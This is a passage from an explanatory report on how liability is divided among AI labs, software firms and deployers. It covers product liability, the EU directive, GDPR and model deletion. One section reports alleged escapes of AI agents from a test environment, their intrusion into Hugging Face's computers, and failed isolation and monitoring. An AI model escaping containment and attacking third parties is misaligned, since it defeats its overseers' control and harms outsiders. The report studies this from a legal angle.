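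The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages and giving them no way to exclude indecent content, which are both features of the system around the model. A claim about the wording of a particular reply would have been harder to treat as a product defect claim, even if that reply had done more damage. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, places the ruling in a line of American social media cases in which judges look at how a product works and how its maker designed it, instead of asking whether it is a physical object.

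Garcia also sued Google, claiming that it had supplied components. Under American law, the maker of a component can generally be liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in building it into a finished product and the combination is defective. A company that only sells a sound, general-purpose part is usually not liable on the second ground, because it has no say in what the buyer makes with it.

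Google was more involved with Character.AI than an ordinary seller would be. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* says the technology came out of Google, which later took a licence to it, rehired key engineers and provided cloud services. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* reports that Garcia alleged Google contributed to the app's design and supplied technical infrastructure essential to running it. The judge concluded that, if these allegations were true, Google had "substantially participated in integrating its models into Character A.I." and could be liable as a component maker.

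Google rejected this. A spokesperson told Law360 that the two companies were entirely separate and that Google had not made the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families before a jury had decided the dispute, so the case never established that a language model can be a defective component.

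The laboratory in the refund example is less exposed to liability than Google was, because it sells access to a general-purpose model and had no part in designing the assistant. If it sent engineers to help the software firm choose the prompts and tools, an injured customer could make Garcia's argument. This gives laboratories some reason to avoid involvement in their customers' products, which would be bad for safety. The effect should be limited, since American courts don't usually treat technical advice about a component as substantial participation.

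### The new European rules

The EU's Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud, which settles for the EU a point that Character Technologies disputed in Florida. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

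The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. If an error by the refund assistant cost a customer a €240 refund she was owed, she would have to rely on her contract with the travel company or on consumer law.

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his journey, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages. It did not need to know who had built the chatbot or its model to reach that decision.

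The customer who stopped taking her heart medicine could use the directive, because she suffered an injury. She could claim against several companies.

| Company | When it would be liable | Main way to avoid liability |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | The finished assistant is defective and caused the injury | Show that the assistant was as safe as people could expect |
| Travel company | It presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the assistant | Show that customers would not take it for the manufacturer |
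| Laboratory | Its model is a defective component that made the assistant defective | Show that the defect came from the assistant's design or from the software firm's instructions |

The travel company's branding therefore matters more here than under the AI Act, where changing the logo alone makes a company the provider of a system only if that system is high-risk.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use it, how it works with other products, and how any ability to keep learning affects it. It is an open question whether a general-purpose model is defective because it sometimes gives bad medical advice. A laboratory that warned its customers not to rely on the model for such advice could argue that the fault was in an assistant built on the model without a filter. An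 injured person could reply that the laboratory knew that software which talks to the public will receive medical questions, whatever its maker intended.

If more than one company is liable, the customer can recover her full loss from any one of them. Suppose a court values her injury at €100,000 and would assign 70% of the responsibility to the software firm, 20% to the laboratory and 10% to the travel company. She can demand the full sum from the laboratory, which can then try to recover €80,000 from the other two. If the software firm is bankrupt, the laboratory may not recover that firm's €70,000 share. The rule moves the risk that one company can't pay from the injured person to the liable companies that can.

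The directive also makes the case easier to prove. A judge can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The judge must then presume it unless the company proves otherwise. The customer doesn't have to establish whether the model, the prompt or a missing filter was to blame, because the software firm is liable for the finished assistant.

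### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. OpenAI had made the models and controlled the tests and the monitoring, so the case is more about what it should have foreseen than about how to divide blame between suppliers.

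The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. It points out that OpenAI fits safeguards to the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training. It alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

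Testers often use helpful-only versions of a model for good reason, so removing safeguards for a test isn't careless in itself. The allegation is stronger when it concerns the system around the test. A developer that removes the safeguards from a model with advanced hacking abilities has to rely on isolating the test computers and having someone monitor them, and California says both the isolation and the monitoring failed.

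California bases its claims against OpenAI on public nuisance and unfair competition law. It wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and impose civil penalties. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue. A public nuisance claim concerns a continuing danger to the public, so California doesn't need to present each injured person's case.

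OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. The company said it has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for detecting when agents depart from its instructions or goals. The first point may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but not that the danger was unforeseeable, since every major laboratory has identified it. The later improvements may matter more to what a judge orders than to whether the company was at fault in July. California's allegations remain unproven.

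Some members of Congress want to make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would do this, according to Transformer's article on the three federal proposals. An injured third party like Hugging Face would then not have to argue over whether the developer meant any harm.

The rule's effect on ordinary products would depend on how the final text defines a model's action. A language model can only output a request, which other software has to carry out. If the refund assistant's harness ran a harmful command without checking it, a court would have to decide whether the model or the software firm's code had acted. The laboratory would have little liability under a narrow reading, but a broad one would make it liable for every careless harness its customers write. Covering only systems run by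 their developer, as OpenAI's was in July, would avoid this problem but exclude most commercial products.

### Are there personal data in the weights?

Some people object to what a model contains, regardless of which product uses it. In privacy disputes, they usually say that a laboratory trained the model on their personal data without a legal basis and that the data are still in its weights. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to show, correct or delete the personal data it holds about them. If the weights contain such data, those rights may apply to them.

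In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data. It reasoned that the software breaks text into tokens, which are mostly too small to identify anyone, and that training then turns the relationships between tokens into numbers. On this view, the model retains only patterns in language. The authority didn't think known techniques for extracting training data were enough to change this conclusion.

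The authority's practical conclusions closely follow the distinction between model and system. It concluded that storing a model is not in itself processing personal data, and that people can exercise their rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs but not over the model in it. It also concluded that if a laboratory broke the law when training a model, another company's use of that model is not automatically unlawful.

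The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national authorities, took a different view in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so authorities have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data through ordinary queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

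Hamburg's argument about tokens is weak, because a sequence can identify a person even if none of its tokens can. The probability that a model continues a prompt with a particular sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = Πₜ p(xₜ | prompt, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose somebody's home address is 20 tokens long. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, sampling at temperature 1 will produce the whole address 82% of the time. If it gives each a probability of 0.1, the chance is one in 10²⁰. Nobody could find the address by reading the weights in either case, but in the first case anyone with the right prompt can get it.

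Hamburg's assumption that most individual documents leave no recoverable trace is more plausible. The Board's test allows for this because it depends on what people can extract from a model rather than how its parameters are arranged. But the test is hard to meet. A laboratory that trained on a large share of the public web would have to show that extraction is unlikely for everyone mentioned there, and a failed attempt to extract one person's address is little evidence that another person's can't be extracted.

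The Board's opinion carries more weight than one authority's discussion paper, although only the courts can settle the law. The opinion also affects companies that took no part in the training. If the model still contains personal data, the software firm should make an appropriate check on whether the laboratory developed it lawfully. If the model is anonymous, a breach of the law during training doesn't affect whether the firm's later use of it is lawful.

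Copyright owners have raised a similar dispute. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models counted as copies inside those models. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London ruled the same month that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the training photographs.

### Remedies that leave the model alone

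A remedy may change only the product even when the complaint concerns the model's training. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data in ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The regulator found, among other things, that OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for using personal data in training.

OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after giving users more information and more ways to exercise their rights. According to Sun and colleagues, the company did not publicly explain whether it had removed or isolated the personal data from earlier training. The changes could help future users but do little for a person whose data had already shaped the model's parameters. In December 2024, the Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million, a penalty that may discourage future breaches but doesn't remove data from a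 model. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

OpenAI made both the model and the chatbot, so the Garante had only one company to deal with. If the Garante had given the same order to the software firm in the refund example, the firm could have switched the assistant off or added notices, but it could not have changed the model's training. Sun and colleagues suggest using their definitions to identify who can comply. A dispute about training data concerns the model, while one about documents the software retrieves concerns the system.

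Clearview AI, an American company, sold a search engine for faces. Its software converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers, and in simplified form reports a match when

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ < τ

where f is the trained network, a is the photograph that a customer uploads, b is a photograph in the database, and τ is a threshold for how similar the two lists must be. The network f is the model. The stored lists and the threshold are parts of the system. By 2024, Clearview had collected more than 50 billion pictures from public websites for its database.

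The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview in Illinois, and the two sides settled in 2022. Clearview agreed to deny most private businesses in the United States access to the database, and to deny access to all customers in Illinois for five years. It admitted no liability. The settlement did not restrict the algorithm, which Clearview could still sell without the database in other states. Regulators in the EU, Canada and Australia were stricter, concluding that the embeddings were themselves biometric data linked to identifiable people.

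Whether the American settlement was an adequate remedy depends on the harm. Without the database, the network can compare two photographs but can't identify a stranger, so the settlement was a sensible response to the danger of a private company identifying people in the street. It did nothing for people who objected to Clearview using their faces to train the network.

Authorities can go further and order a developer to delete a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. The European Data Protection Board's opinion also mentions deletion as a possible measure when a developer trained a model unlawfully. Such an order is realistic for a small photo app, but deleting a leading language model would destroy something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and break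 every product built on it, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. A regulator will be tempted to order a filter instead, which hides the data from users of one product but leaves it in the model's weights. Whether a filter is enough depends partly on who else has a copy of the model.

### Blaming the other component

One worry about these rules is that an injured person will face several companies that each blame someone else's part of the system. AlienChat's developers blamed the model, and Google denied having supplied any component of Character.AI. xAI attributed Grok's antisemitic posts to code that it called independent of the model, although xAI was responsible for both. An injured customer who saw only a chat window can't judge such claims.

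The other worry is that laboratories will be held responsible for uses they can't see. A laboratory may have thousands of customers and not know most of their policies, tools or users. If courts made it liable for whatever those customers built, it might read more of their traffic, refuse to serve hospitals and schools, or stop publishing model weights, none of which would have made AlienChat's developers more careful.

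An old test of negligence helps to show how far a laboratory's responsibility should go. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P · L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a filter for medical questions would cost the software firm €10,000 a year and prevent a one-in-ten chance of a €200,000 injury. The expected harm is €20,000, so the firm should buy the filter. Retraining the model to handle such questions better might cost the laboratory €1 million, which is far too much to spend on one refund assistant. But if a thousand products run on the model and each carries the same risk, the expected harm is €20 million, and the laboratory ought to pay for the retraining.

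The laboratory can know this without seeing any of those thousand products, because it only has to foresee that some of them will receive medical questions. The same reasoning gives it a defence when a customer does something unusual, such as building a lookup tool that shows one traveller's booking to another. The calculation also depends on what the customers do, because retraining prevents fewer injuries if most of the products already have good filters.

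Blame-shifting seems the more serious of the two worries for injured people, since they have the least information and can't negotiate with any of the companies. The new European rules address this reasonably well by letting injured people claim from the maker of the finished product and leaving the companies to argue among themselves. The rules also protect a laboratory whose model was sound from paying for another firm's bad design. That protection is less certain when the model contributed to the harm, because a laboratory with a small share of the blame may still have to pay a bankrupt customer's share. Laboratories can respond by asking customers to carry insurance, which would probably raise prices for small firms.

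Contracts can divide the cost of compensation between the laboratory and the software firm, but they can't take away the injured customer's rights under the directive. Both companies therefore have a strong reason to keep good records. If the laboratory can show the exact input its model received, it may be able to prove that the software firm's prompt told the assistant to answer medical questions. If it withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the model was defective unless the laboratory proves otherwise.
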